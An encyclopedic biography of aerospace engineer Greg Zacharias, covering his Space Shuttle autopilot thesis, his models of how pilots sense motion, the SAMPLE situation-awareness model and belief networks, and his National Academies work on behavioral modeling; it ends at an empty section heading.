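# Greg Zacharias: from MIT control engineering to Air Force Chief Scientist

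## Who is Greg Zacharias, and how did he come to work on the Space Shuttle's autopilot?

Greg L. Zacharias is an American aerospace engineer who works on how people and automatic systems share control of aircraft and other machines. He was Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018 and then, until 2021, chief scientist to the Pentagon official who oversees weapons testing. Before those jobs, he spent three decades at Charles River Analytics, a research company he co-founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He began his career as a young Air Force officer in Houston, working on flight control for the Space Shuttle years before it first flew.

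Zacharias earned all three of his degrees in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): a bachelor's in 1967, a master's in 1974 and a doctorate in 1977. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a National Research Council report on military simulation that he helped to write, gives the fullest account of his early jobs in its biographical note. He first worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston on an Air Force assignment, then as a research engineer at the Draper Laboratory in Cambridge. From 1977 to 1983 he was a senior scientist at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm, and in 1983 he co-founded Charles River Analytics. The company announced that he had retired as its president to join the Air Force and that a successor took over on June 1, 2015.

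The Chief Scientist of the Air Force is the civilian who advises the service's secretary and chief of staff on science and technology. Zacharias was the 35th, according to *AF assigns new chief scientist* (Haux, 2015), an article written for the service. He had already spent eight years on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), a group of outside experts who study technical questions for the service. He contributed to nine of the board's summer studies, according to ITIF's *Greg Zacharias*, a think tank's profile that also gives the eight-year figure and appears to follow his official biography. After his time as Chief Scientist, he worked for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also stands for the director's office), who oversees realistic testing of US weapon systems. AIAA's *Greg Zacharias*, a profile from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics,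 dates that job to 2018–2021 and lists his current affiliation as Pasteur Labs, an AI and simulation company. He joined Pasteur Labs in 2022 as director of government solutions.

### Feedback control, and what a computer does to it

Feedback control means steering a system by repeatedly measuring its error and correcting it. In an autopilot, a sensor first measures the vehicle's motion. A rate gyro, for instance, measures how fast the nose is rising or falling. An estimator turns the raw readings, which are noisy and sometimes indirect, into a best guess at the vehicle's attitude and rate of turn. A formula called the control law converts the gap between the estimated and desired attitude into a command. An actuator then moves a control surface or opens a thruster valve. The sensor measures the vehicle's response, and the loop repeats.

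A very simple control law for pitch, the up-and-down angle of the nose, looks like this:

elevator command = K1 × (desired angle − estimated angle) − K2 × estimated pitch rate

The first term drives the nose toward the desired angle. On its own, it would tend to make the nose swing past that angle and have to come back. The second term opposes the nose's motion and damps the swing. K1 and K2 are called gains, and choosing them is a large part of the work. No single pair of values works for a vehicle returning from orbit, because the elevator has almost no effect in the thin upper air but becomes powerful lower down.

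An analogue autopilot does all this continuously. A digital one reads its sensors at fixed instants, computes a command, and holds that command until the next one is ready. Its output is a staircase instead of a smooth curve, and on average it trails the curve by half a step.

Suppose, using numbers chosen for convenience, that the computer samples every 0.08 seconds. The loop then acts on the vehicle about half a step, or 0.04 seconds, late. If the motion to be controlled oscillates at 3 radians per second, or one full cycle in roughly 2.1 seconds, the lag is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 radians, about 7 degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

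A correction that arrives half a cycle late, at 180 degrees, pushes in the same direction as the error and feeds the oscillation it should suppress. Engineers keep a reserve against this, called the phase margin, which the sensors, filters and actuators already reduce before sampling reduces it further. The 7 degrees lost to sampling is about a sixth of a 45-degree margin. The loss is larger in an autopilot that responds faster, since the same delay produces 14 degrees of lag at 6 radians per second.

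Sampling also misses whatever happens between samples. A structural vibration at 9 cycles per second, sampled 10 times a second, produces the same readings as a slow sway at 1 cycle per second, so the autopilot will steer against a sway that does not exist. Thrusters are either on or off, and if the computer can switch them only once per sampling period, the shortest possible burst lasts one full period, however small the correction needed.

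These effects caused problems on the real shuttle. The simulation study *Effects of modifications to the space shuttle entry guidance and control systems* concerned a control system that was sensitive to the guidance software's sampling rate. This sensitivity made the controls cycle back and forth. Changes to the software removed the cycling and reduced the thruster fuel the vehicle needed.

The designers also had to choose the sampling rate before they had good data on how the airframe would behave. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, an official history of the shuttle's electronics, the only experience with digital autopilots came from Apollo, a spacecraft with no aircraft characteristics. Cautious engineers proposed 50 or 100 samples a second. The people responsible for the computers pressed for far fewer because the machines had little capacity to spare. The two sides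 settled on 25 a second, with at most 20 milliseconds between receiving an input and issuing a command. By the arithmetic above, half of the 40-millisecond sampling period plus the 20-millisecond allowance again gives a delay of 0.04 seconds, or 7 degrees of phase lag at 3 radians per second.

### The master's thesis of 1974

Zacharias wrote his master's thesis, *A digital autopilot for the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1974), in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. John L. Deyst, Jr. and Donald C. Fraser supervised it. It is unusually long for a master's thesis, at 568 pages, of which only the last four are bibliography.

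The length is less surprising given the design that already existed on paper. NASA's *Digital Flight Control Software Design Requirements* (1973) set out the joint work of the two institutions where Zacharias held his first jobs, the Guidance and Control Systems Branch in Houston and Draper's Control and Flight Dynamics Division. It shows what designing a digital autopilot for the shuttle involved in the year before he submitted. Its title page names only senior NASA managers, so it cannot show who devised which part, and nothing in it should be credited to Zacharias personally.

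One program had to control the shuttle from launch to touchdown. Kenneth Cox, who headed the Houston branch, and Minott and Peller, engineers at shuttle builder Rockwell, later wrote in *Space shuttle digital flight control system* that the same system had to fly a booster, a spacecraft, a reentry vehicle and a conventional aircraft. The 1973 design handled this with an executive routine that ran the same sequence on every pass and called different algorithms for each phase of flight. It read all the inputs at a single point in each pass, so every measurement came from the same moment. Then it updated the estimate, applied the control law, sent the commands, and prepared the estimate for the next pass.

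Much of the ingenuity went into saving computing time. For the aircraft-like phase below Mach 0.9, which the engineers called cruise, NASA's document specified three sampling rates: ten times a second for angles, twice a second for speed, and once every two seconds for altitude. The program staggered the speed and altitude calculations so that they never fell on the same pass. Sampling ten times a second already added a delay of half a step, or 0.05 seconds. At 3 radians per second, that is almost 9 degrees of phase lag, so any further delay inside the computer mattered.

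The engineers attacked that delay by cutting each filter (the calculation that smooths or reshapes a signal) in two. For a filter that draws on the two previous samples, the first half is a single line:

output = a1 × input + M1

Here a1 is a fixed coefficient and M1 is a number left over from the previous pass. The program issues its command from this output straight away. Only afterwards does it do the remaining work and store the results for next time:

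M1 = a2 × input − a3 × output + M2

M2 = a4 × input − a5 × output

The filter needs five multiplications, but only one has to be done between the measurement and the command. The output is the same as if all five were done together, and it is ready sooner.

Entry, the descent from orbit into the atmosphere, was the hardest phase and the one closest to Zacharias's assignment. The vehicle began entry at hypersonic speed and a high angle of attack (nose well above the direction of travel), controlled entirely by thrusters, and finished below the speed of sound, flying on its aerodynamic surfaces. The July 1973 revision extended the entry controller down to subsonic speed, which eliminated a separate transition phase, and added a state estimator. It also made the elevator trim respond to feedback in early entry instead of following a fixed schedule, as it had in the previous version.

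The design was still far from final. It treated the vehicle as a rigid body, though its filters allowed for bending and sloshing propellant, and it did not yet handle redundant sensors or actuators. It also included throttle control for powered horizontal flight, whereas the actual orbiter returned from space as a glider.

None of Zacharias's biographies says that any of his thesis work flew. The National Research Council note says he was responsible in Houston for "preliminary design definition" of the reentry flight control system, but entry control kept changing for years afterwards. NASA's history calls its design "a long and difficult process", chiefly because the shuttle would meet its whole range of speeds on its first orbital flight, with large uncertainties in the predicted aerodynamics. In the final scheme, thrusters worked alone at first. The aerodynamic surfaces then gradually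 took over, in roll, then pitch, then yaw, until the thrusters shut off at about Mach 3.5. The crew also had switches to change the control system's behaviour if the predictions turned out wrong.

Draper was responsible for only part of the final system, which is another reason for caution. Phil Hattis, who joined the laboratory in 1974, said in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare that Draper handled control outside the atmosphere, down to 400,000 feet. If the thesis dealt with flight below that height, its ideas would have had to go through other organisations to reach the operational software. Zacharias most likely contributed to the early design effort, and most of what engineers wrote down at that stage was later replaced.

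### Houston, Draper and some loose dates

*Zacharias Pays Back Air Force as Chief Scientist*, a post on the satellite operator Intelsat's blog, states that Zacharias's job as a lieutenant inspired his thesis. A company blog post written four decades later is weak evidence, but the subject matter and the dates make the claim easy to believe.

It is less clear what Zacharias did in the years just after 1967. He told Haux that he had been "a second lieutenant assigned to Johnson Space Center back in the '70s". Officers normally leave that rank, the lowest, within about two years, so he probably did not enter active service straight after his bachelor's degree, unless he misremembered the date slightly. Graduate study or a delayed commission would explain the gap, but his published biographies confirm neither and give no dates for the Houston posting.

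Several later profiles muddle the order of events. ITIF's begins with Draper and omits Houston. The biography in the National Academies' *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation*, a 2008 report that he co-chaired, runs backwards from BBN through Draper to Houston, where it calls him an Air Force "research attaché" to the shuttle programme. That title sounds like liaison work, but the 1998 note describes the same posting as an engineering job with a design responsibility, and says explicitly that the Draper work built on the "previous" assignment in Houston. The note is the earliest and most specific of these accounts, and the others are compatible with it once their lists are read in the right direction.

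Zacharias left BBN in 1983, long before Raytheon owned it. In 2015, Air Force Times used the firm's current name when it described him, then the incoming Chief Scientist, as a former senior scientist at "Raytheon BBN Technologies". A reader could take this for a recent job with a large defence contractor.

The Draper years have no exact dates either, though they must have ended by 1977. The laboratory had been part of MIT until July 1, 1973, when it became an independent non-profit corporation (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 2019, *Draper at 25*), so an engineer moving between the shuttle programme, the laboratory and an MIT degree was among people who already worked together. At Draper his focus shifted to the interface between pilot and vehicle, according to the National Research Council note. Besides its automatic modes, the shuttle's autopilot had manual and semi-automatic ones in which a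 person closed part of the control loop, with delays and sensing errors that no designer could specify in advance. His 1977 doctoral thesis took up one part of that problem, how people sense their own motion.

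## How did he model a pilot's sense of motion?

A pilot senses the aircraft's motion through the inner ear and the eyes. The inner ear's vestibular system detects rotation, tilt and linear acceleration of the head, while the eyes see the outside world move past. The two normally agree in flight but often cannot in a simulator, because the cabin has only a few metres to move. The simulator's designer therefore needs to know what a pilot will feel when the picture shows one motion and the cabin makes another.

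Zacharias began his doctoral work at MIT under a NASA grant on this problem. According to the grant's final report, *Research on Integration of Visual and Motion Cues for Flight Simulation* (Young, Oman and Curry, 1977), the laboratory's Link GAT-1 trainer, a small cockpit on a moving base, normally rolled only about a sixth as far as the aircraft it imitated. The MIT group hoped to supply some of the missing sensation visually. Stripes sliding past the windows can make a stationary person feel he is turning the other way, much as a train passenger seems to move when the neighbouring train pulls out. But this illusion takes 3 to 10 seconds to develop, and the roll into the turn the group wanted to imitate lasted 3 seconds. In the experiment, the stripes had little effect on how fast people felt they were rolling.

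The inner ear has the opposite weakness. Its semicircular canals contain fluid that lags behind when the head starts to turn and bends a small flap with sensory hairs at its base. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the flap springs back and the sensation fades. In his later survey *Motion Cue Models for Pilot-Vehicle Analysis* (1978), Zacharias gave the usual approximation for all but very fast movements:

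felt rotation rate / actual rotation rate = Ts / (Ts + 1)

Here s is the control engineer's symbol for taking a rate of change, and T is about 10 seconds for yaw (rotation about the body's vertical axis). When a steady turn starts suddenly, the sensation therefore drops to 37 per cent of its initial strength after 10 seconds and to about 5 per cent after 30.

### Cancelling a rotation one can feel

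Zacharias's thesis, *Motion sensation dependence on visual and vestibular cues* (1977), dealt with yaw. His advisers were Richard Held, Charles Oman and Laurence Young, the grant's principal investigator. The basic idea for his model came partly from Young, who had sketched a nonlinear model of how the senses combine in 1970. Oman wrote in *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict* (1980) that Zacharias "formalized and evaluated" Young's model.

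There was already some evidence for it. In a 1973 experiment, Young and three colleagues turned people in the Link trainer while moving stripes gave them the illusion of rotation. The subjects took longer to notice a real acceleration that opposed the illusion. When the conflict between the visual and real motion came on quickly, the illusion collapsed and the subjects relied on the inner ear for a while. But the experimenters relied on what people reported feeling, and people are slow and inexact at reporting a changing sensation.

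Zacharias instead sat each subject in a cabin that could rotate about a vertical axis and had him use a control to cancel any rotation he felt. The subject's own sensation served as the sensor in a feedback loop, so any rotation he failed to feel went uncorrected and showed up in the record. A disturbance kept turning the cabin. Huang (1983), in *Visual and Motion Cues in Lateral and Pitch Simulator Stabilization*, an MIT thesis that extended the method to other kinds of motion, explains that without a disturbance the subject could simply do nothing. The cabin was most likely the Link trainer, since the laboratory had already used it for yaw experiments with moving stripes.

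The subjects performed the task in three visual environments. Huang's choices for the pitch version show the reasoning behind such a set. An uncovered window let the subject see the cabin's motion relative to the room. A pattern fixed to the cabin gave no visual cue of motion, so the subject had to rely mostly on the inner ear. A pattern drifting at constant speed gave a slow, misleading visual cue.

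A person's hands are slow too, so a late correction could come from a delay in either sensation or steering. In *Manual control of yaw motion with combined visual and vestibular cues*, Zacharias and Young (1977) corrected for the steering by measuring performance in a comparable task that used only visible motion. They could then estimate how strongly, and with what delay, each sense contributed to felt rotation at each frequency.

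The results fitted a model that adds the outputs of two parallel channels, one visual and one vestibular. The channels are complementary, so each supplies what the other lacks. Vestibular cues dominated above 0.05 Hz, which is one cycle every 20 seconds.

A pair of first-order filters, the simplest kind, illustrates the principle. These are not the filters that Zacharias fitted to his data. Let r be the frequency of the motion divided by 0.05 Hz. Then:

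visual gain = 1 / √(1 + r²)

vestibular gain = r / √(1 + r²)

If a cabin swings back and forth at 0.01 Hz, one cycle every 100 seconds, the visual gain is about 0.98 and the vestibular gain 0.20. At 0.5 Hz, one cycle every 2 seconds, they are about 0.10 and 0.995. At the crossover both are 0.71. The gains add up to more than one because the visual output lags behind the true motion and the vestibular output runs ahead of it, with the two always a quarter of a cycle apart. Added together as waves, they reproduce the motion exactly.

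The crossover frequency is higher than the ear's physics alone would require. With T at 10 seconds, the canals still pass on about 95 per cent of a rotation at 0.05 Hz. On these figures, the brain starts to rely on vision while the inner ear's signal is still strong.

### When the eyes and the inner ear disagree

Fixed filters blend the two signals even when they conflict, so they cannot reproduce the collapse of the illusion that Young's group had seen in 1973. Zacharias therefore added a nonlinear part that changes the weights according to how well the two senses agree. *A review of human sensory dynamics* (2016), which covers the senses drivers use, describes the mechanism.

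The model first computes the signal the inner ear should send if the eyes are right, by passing the visually perceived motion through a copy of the canals' dynamics. It subtracts this expected signal from the actual vestibular signal, and the difference is the conflict. A high-pass filter then lets any lasting conflict fade. The size of the remaining conflict sets a gain K between 0 and 1, which determines the weight on vision. A large conflict drives K to zero, so the model ignores the visual cue. When the conflict is small, K lies between 0.5 and 1, depending on the strength of the visual cue. Zacharias chose a bell-shaped cosine curve for the weighting because it was simple, and the scheme was meant to match the felt motion only qualitatively.

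Suppose a person sits still and the visible surroundings suddenly begin to rotate. If the person were really turning, the canals would respond strongly, but they don't. This conflict is large, so K falls to zero and the person feels stationary. In a real steady turn, however, the canals' response would die away after some seconds, so the lack of a response gradually stops conflicting with what the person sees. K then rises and the illusion of turning begins. The model thus gives a reason for the delay that made moving stripes of so little use for a three-second roll.

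Zacharias and Young published the full account in a journal in 1981. Huang credits them with the first quantitative cue-conflict model of this kind. The model covered only rotation about a vertical axis, which doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the body. Pitch and roll also involve the otoliths, inner-ear organs that respond to both gravity and linear acceleration, so their signals alone don't show whether a person has tilted or changed speed.

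### The pilot as an estimator

To predict how well someone would fly, engineers needed more than a model of sensation. They needed a human operator model, a mathematical description of the person that they could combine with a model of the aircraft. By 1977 a leading candidate was the optimal control model, which treats the pilot as a noisy estimator of the vehicle's state followed by a near-optimal controller. Kleinman, Baron and Levison had developed it over the previous decade, and Levison was working on motion cues at BBN, the research firm Zacharias joined that year.

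The model starts with the quantities a pilot can perceive, such as bank angle and roll rate, then delays them and adds random noise. A Kalman filter, a standard kind of estimator, works out the aircraft's state from them. On each cycle it predicts the next state from what the pilot knows about the aircraft and the control inputs, then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + G × (measurement − expected measurement)

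The gain G is large when the measurements are reliable and small when they are noisy. A predictor then compensates for the delay, and the controller issues the commands that minimize a weighted sum of flying error and control effort. This assumes that a trained pilot does about as well as these human limits allow.

There were two obvious ways to add physical motion to the model. The simpler was to extend the list of things the pilot perceives, such as by adding roll acceleration, which is easier to feel than to see. The more elaborate was to put equations for the inner ear between the aircraft and the pilot. In 1977 Levison and Andrew Junker of the Air Force's Aerospace Medical Research Laboratory compared the two approaches using data from people who controlled roll in a moving simulator. They fitted one version with the longer list and two with different equations for the inner ear. Neither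 set of equations improved the fit, and one made it substantially worse.

This made it difficult to put a physiologist's model of the ear directly into a model of the pilot. Junker's laboratory commissioned BBN to review the available models, and Junker directed the contract. Zacharias wrote the report, which appeared in 1978. He had intended to pick the best model but decided it was more useful to ask whether any of them suited a pilot at the controls.

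His main complaint was that researchers had concentrated on yaw, while most of the rotation a pilot encounters is in pitch and roll. An earlier review of 25 studies of the smallest detectable rotation had included just one on pitch and one on roll. It also wasn't safe to apply the yaw results to the other axes. When Melvill Jones and colleagues measured T from how long people went on feeling a rotation, they got about 10 seconds in yaw but only 5 in pitch and 6 in roll.

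Zacharias also objected to how researchers measured thresholds. Most looked for the smallest acceleration that a person could detect, even though a weak acceleration takes longer to notice than a strong one. He argued that people respond once they reach a certain velocity. If that velocity is 0.12 degrees per second, a roll accelerating at 0.48 degrees per second squared reaches it in a quarter of a second, and one accelerating at half that rate takes half a second. A velocity threshold therefore predicts how long a person will take to notice a motion, as well as whether they will notice it. He suspected that a busy pilot would have higher thresholds than a passive subject in a laboratory, though knowing what motion to expect might lower them. *A review of human sensory dynamics* reports that in later experiments, thresholds during active control were around 1.6 times as high as passive ones.

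The report offers three possible explanations for Levison and Junker's result. One is that the motions in such experiments mostly fell within the range of frequencies that the inner ear transmits faithfully, so including equations for the ear made little difference. Another is that those equations came largely from yaw experiments, while the task was roll. The third is that the approach itself was mistaken, because a pilot may have no direct access to the raw signals from the ear, only to an estimate the brain has made by combining them. The third explanation is the most far-reaching, but the first alone would explain why the simple version did just as well.

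In a 1974 MIT thesis, Charles Ormsby had developed a model that combined signals from the canals and otoliths into such an estimate. Zacharias thought it promising but insufficiently tested, and its nonlinear parts would have made the optimal control model nonlinear and less convenient to work with. He recommended building a new perceptual estimator in the same linear form as the Kalman filter already in the pilot model. Vestibular research would guide its structure, and its parameters would come from tracking experiments in moving simulators.

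His thesis had shown how to do something similar by inferring sensation from a person's control movements. He acknowledged the theoretical objection that measuring a pilot's inputs and outputs cannot uniquely separate the estimator from the controller, but he answered that the optimal control model had separated them well enough in practice. That argument is fair for predicting performance but weaker for claims about what the brain is doing.

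### Speed and distance from visual flow

The yaw experiments reduced vision to a single rotation rate, but a pilot flying low over terrain gets far more visual information. Every visible point drifts across the field of view, and the overall pattern, called optical flow, depends on how the aircraft is moving. In 1985 Zacharias modelled what a pilot could learn from this flow, working with Sinacori and with Alper Caglayan, his business partner at Charles River Analytics. Their model takes noisy samples of the flow at a number of points and uses least squares to estimate the pilot's own motion. It finds the motion that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the measured flow and the flow that motion would produce.

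The geometry sets a limit on what any such method can recover. For a stationary point at distance d:

flow at that point = effect of rotation + (velocity across the line of sight) / d

Rotation moves near and far points by the same angle, so a pilot can estimate it from the flow without knowing distances. The flow caused by translation depends on velocity divided by distance. An aircraft travelling at 50 metres per second, 100 metres above flat ground, sees the point directly beneath it slide backwards at 0.5 radians per second. At 100 metres per second and 200 metres up, the flow is identical, both at that point and across the rest of the ground. More samples reduce the effect of noise but cannot remove this ambiguity. To get speed in metres per second, the pilot needs other information, such as an altimeter reading or the known size of an object in view.

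Flow does show the direction of travel and the ratio of distance to speed. For a point straight ahead, that ratio is the time until the aircraft reaches it. A pilot trying to avoid a hill may need to know that time more than the speed itself.

### What later research did with the 1981 model

Later research supports the division by frequency. *Multisensory effects on somatosensation* (2016), which tested how vision, the inner ear and touch interact, reports that all studies have found that vision dominates at low frequencies and the inner ear at high ones. But when Huang tried the method on sideways motion, the subjects responded too little to the conflicting visual motion for him to work out the separate contribution of each sense.

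Other engineers modified the conflict model. Borah and colleagues changed the weighting function and fed the result into a Kalman filter. Telban and Cardullo added a gradual drift of felt motion towards visible motion, and their simulations reproduced the delays measured in earlier experiments. *A review of human sensory dynamics* describes both versions and notes that the later one still needs wider testing.

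A larger change was the move to statistical theories of perception, which hold that the brain weights each sense by its reliability, measured as the inverse of its variance. If the visual estimate of a turn has a variance of 1 and the vestibular estimate a variance of 4, vision gets 80 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is more precise than either alone. Zacharias's K depends instead on disagreement between the senses. Reliability cannot replace disagreement, because a sense can be consistent and still be wrong. Körding and colleagues brought disagreement back in with a model in which the brain first judges whether two cues come from the same source. Several experiments found near-optimal weighting of vision and the inner ear, but in a study by de Winkel and colleagues, the theory fitted only three of eight participants.

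Simulator researchers have meanwhile measured how much disagreement between visual and physical motion people will tolerate. In *Perception of Combined Visual and Inertial Low-Frequency Yaw Motion*, Valente Pais, van Paassen and colleagues studied the "coherence zone", the range of physical motions that feel consistent with a given visual motion without matching it. Simulator designers in 1977 wanted to know something close to this, and measuring it requires no theory of how the brain resolves the conflict.

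The most direct evidence against the 1981 model comes from Wright and colleagues, who moved people up and down while showing them recordings of the real surroundings. The visual motion was sometimes larger than the physical motion or out of sync with it. When the visual motion was large, it outweighed the inner ear's signals, whatever they were, whereas Zacharias's model predicts that people would disregard it. Because the subjects moved vertically and viewed a realistic scene, the result does not refute the model for yaw, but it is evidence against using the same weighting rule for motion in general.

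## What did he build at Charles River Analytics, and what did he advise the government?

Charles River Analytics was only two years old when it produced the visual-flow model of 1985. According to the company's own short history, its purpose was to do research for the US government. Zacharias probably founded it with his business partner, Alper Caglayan, but the company's history names no founders, and his biographies from ITIF and the National Academies don't name a co-founder. Zacharias started as vice president and later became president.

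Charles River Analytics earned its money mainly from research contracts. In 2014, Zacharias's last full year in charge, it announced a $5.7 million contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to advance machine learning. DARPA also awarded it about $2.4 million to protect printers, phones and similar devices from malicious built-in software. The Office of Naval Research paid $500,000 for work on how human intuition operates and how to train it. Other customers included the Air Force, other parts of the Navy, NASA and an intelligence research agency. The company let outsiders use some of its software for free, including Figaro, a programming language for reasoning under uncertainty, and a program that estimates a robot's motion by combining data from its sensors.

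Zacharias reorganised the company in 2007, mainly to cope with its growth, and later put Karen Harper, who had joined in 1997, in charge of all its operating divisions. In 2012 the company became wholly employee-owned through a stock ownership plan. Harper succeeded him in June 2015 after a year of planning, as Charles River Analytics (2015) announced. The company joined GRVTY, a national security business, at the start of 2026.

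### SAMPLE, a model of a pilot making decisions

In 1995 Zacharias and four colleagues presented SAMPLE, the Situation Awareness Model for Pilot-in-the-Loop Evaluation, at a conference at a Navy air warfare centre in Maryland. The optimal control model of the 1970s could hold an aircraft on course but could not represent a pilot working out that another aircraft is about to attack and deciding how to respond. SAMPLE kept the older model's estimator and added decision-making.

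It belonged to a line of models that began around 1980 with PROCRU, which simulated airline crews on the approach to landing. Variants simulated antiaircraft gun crews and nuclear power plant operators. The National Research Council's 1998 report describes the design stage by stage.

The first stage represents what the pilot can see and hear. It adds noise to the information and applies thresholds below which the pilot notices nothing, but it treats every message as heard correctly. The pilot can't watch all the instruments at once, so an attention allocator selects which ones to watch.

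The information then passes to two Kalman filters. One estimates continuous quantities such as altitude, and the other gives the probability that the pilot has detected signs of an important event. Turning a continuous quantity into an event is awkward. If a rule counts another aircraft as "closing fast" above 300 metres per second, a rise from 299 to 301 triggers the event, though no pilot would notice the difference. Zacharias and colleagues later used fuzzy logic for this step, which allows a statement to be partly true, so "closing fast" becomes gradually truer as the speed rises.

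Next, the situation assessor interprets these events. Early versions chose from a fixed list of situations, while later ones assembled a picture of the situation from parts such as the threat, friendly forces, fuel and weapons.

Finally, the model chooses a procedure. Each candidate's expected gain depends on its fixed value and its relevance to the assessed situation. The gain also rises the longer the procedure waits, until the simulated pilot carries it out or the model counts it as missed. A fuel check can therefore be put off for an evasive turn and still get done a minute later. The chosen procedure produces control movements, messages, or requests to look at something in particular. The requests go back to the attention allocator.

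SAMPLE's pilots may choose the wrong procedure because they lack information or have misread the situation, but they always carry out the chosen procedure correctly. The model is therefore useful for studying whether a better display or alarm would help a pilot understand what is going on, but of little use for studying slips such as pressing the wrong switch. Charles River Analytics had long been interested in displays. In an early technical report on measuring display quality, the company criticized conventional assessments for covering legibility and clutter but not how well a display conveyed information.

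### How a belief network updates an assessment

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This follows the three-level definition that the researcher Mica Endsley proposed in 1988. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998), a chapter of the same report, adopts her definition as perhaps the most succinct available. Military users often used the term more narrowly, to mean knowing where friendly and enemy forces were. Some researchers doubted that the term described anything distinct, and Sarter and Woods called it "just a label" for a variety of mental activities.

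Situation awareness is the state of knowledge, and situation assessment is the process that produces it. Early computer models of that process used rules of the form "if these events occur, the situation is S". They performed poorly because they worked only from events to situations, did not account for uncertainty, and kept no record of what had happened a moment before.

A belief network deals with all three problems. It is a diagram in which arrows run from possible situations to the events they would cause, with a table of probabilities for each link. When an event occurs, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each situation.

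Take a made-up case. A pilot detects an unknown aircraft and, from what he knows of the area, puts the chance that it is hostile at 20 per cent. His warning receiver sounds 90 per cent of the time when an aircraft is hostile and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The warning sounds:

P(hostile given warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Out of 100 such aircraft, 20 would be hostile, and 18 of those would set off the warning. Of the 80 harmless ones, 8 would also set it off. So 18 of the 26 warnings, or about 69 per cent, would be for hostile aircraft. If the receiver had given no warning, the probability that the aircraft was hostile would have fallen to under 3 per cent.

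The 69 per cent becomes the starting probability for the next piece of evidence, so earlier evidence still affects the result. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the probability to about 95 per cent. But if both warnings came from one faulty receiver, they would not be independent, and the network would need to include the fault as a possible cause.

The same network can also predict what an aircraft will do. Suppose hostile aircraft turn towards the pilot 80 per cent of the time and harmless ones 20 per cent. The chance of such a turn was 32 per cent before the warning and is about 62 per cent after it. A pilot who expects a turn knows what to look for, and SAMPLE's designers wanted such predictions to guide the search for further evidence.

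Gonsalves and colleagues designed a network for an Army intelligence staff trying to distinguish an enemy's main attack from a supporting one. Someone has to supply all the probabilities in such a network. Its table put the chance of finding T-80 tanks in a Russian division's main attack force at 99 per cent. That figure came from knowledge of Russian doctrine, so the network would be badly wrong about a commander who departed from it.

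### Did it describe real pilots?

Researchers had tested the optimal control model, the source of SAMPLE's perceptual estimator, extensively against data from people, but the situation assessor had not had comparable testing. People familiar with how operators perform had reviewed SAMPLE's results in many projects, but the National Research Council found "no formal validation". Experiments comparing the belief-network models with people in simulators were just beginning in 1998.

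The National Research Council treated such models as prescriptive because they calculate what a person ought to conclude from the evidence, and many experiments had shown that people depart from Bayes' theorem. A pilot who ignored the 20 per cent prior in the example above would put the chance of a hostile aircraft at 90 per cent. A simulated opponent that never makes this mistake could teach trainees to expect the wrong behaviour. The report suggested that modellers might later have to "detune" the networks to match real people, and that improving existing rule-based systems might be more effective than replacing them.

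The report was not independent of Zacharias, who helped write it, and its passage on belief networks reused material from his earlier papers, as a footnote acknowledges. It still criticized SAMPLE, saying that writing the model's procedures looked very laborious. It rated OMAR, a competing model from his former employer BBN, more favorably, placing it among the best compromises between capability and limitations.

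The company kept using SAMPLE and broadened "Pilot" in the model's name to "Person". It also built a graphical toolkit for assembling such models. *AgentWorks* (2021), Charles River Analytics' product sheet for the toolkit, lists decision aids and simulated forces for military training among its uses. These uses show that the approach was practical, but they don't show that people think this way.

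### From one pilot to whole societies

By the mid-2000s the Air Force wanted to model human behaviour well beyond the cockpit, because American forces were fighting insurgents and terrorist networks, and civilians' reactions could matter more than the physical damage from an attack. It asked the National Academies to assess existing models of individuals, organisations and societies, identify the most promising for military use, and advise on what research to fund. Zacharias co-chaired the committee with Jean MacMillan, chief scientist of Aptima, another company that studied human performance for the military. The 13 members worked for more than three years, and their report, *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation: From Individuals to Societies*, appeared in 2008.

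The most expensive failure the committee described was JSIMS, a single simulation meant to serve the training and planning needs of all the armed forces, and eventually their analysts. The project ran from 1995 to 2002 and cost $1.8 billion to develop, and the Pentagon then went back to smaller models. In *Pitfalls, Lessons Learned, and Future Needs*, the National Academies chapter on what had gone wrong, the committee judged in hindsight that the project's chance of success had been "near zero".

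Other mistakes were harder to spot. Modellers often used whatever was available or familiar. Some represented a foreign culture by its scores on a standard list of traits, such as masculinity versus femininity, which are generally no guide to how an adversary will reason. Game theorists tended to assume two sides and a stable equilibrium, though real conflicts rarely have either, and the committee believed this had led to misleading policy advice. Modellers who kept adding variables until their models matched past events ended up with models that were unreliable about new ones. Many committee members admitted to having made one or more of these mistakes.

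The most fundamental problem was validation. Engineers can test a model of a weapon's effect on a tank by firing the weapon at one, but nobody can rerun an insurgency to test a model of it. The committee knew of no model of human or organisational behaviour that the Pentagon had accredited, or formally approved for a particular use. It wanted modellers to stop promising exact predictions and offer a range of possible outcomes instead.

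The National Academies' *Recommendations for Military-Sponsored Modeling Research* proposes "validation for action", which judges a model by whether it helps with the specific decision it is meant to inform. This is reasonable when prediction isn't possible, but it relies heavily on the judgment of users, who may find a plausible model helpful even if it is wrong. As a partial safeguard, the report proposes checking each model against historical data, rival models and the views of several kinds of expert.

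The committee's main recommendation was to fund large programmes in which teams from different disciplines worked on the same military problem with the same data. Military users would help define the problem and judge the results. The committee also called for separate research on theory, uncertainty, data collection, linking models, validation and software tools. It suggested collecting behavioural data from massively multiplayer online games, but admitted this was risky because a game designed for research might not attract enough players.

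Armando Geller, a researcher at George Mason University, reviewed the report in 2009 and recommended it as an overview of American work. He also thought it focused too much on the United States, relied too much on numbers and prediction, and took too bureaucratic a view of how research works. The complaint about prediction is only partly fair, because the committee had warned firmly against exact forecasts. Geller also wanted "a more open critique in front of their client" and more attention to ethics. The committee had criticized JSIMS bluntly, but this carried little risk because the Pentagon had abandoned that project years earlier.

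### Adviser and contractor

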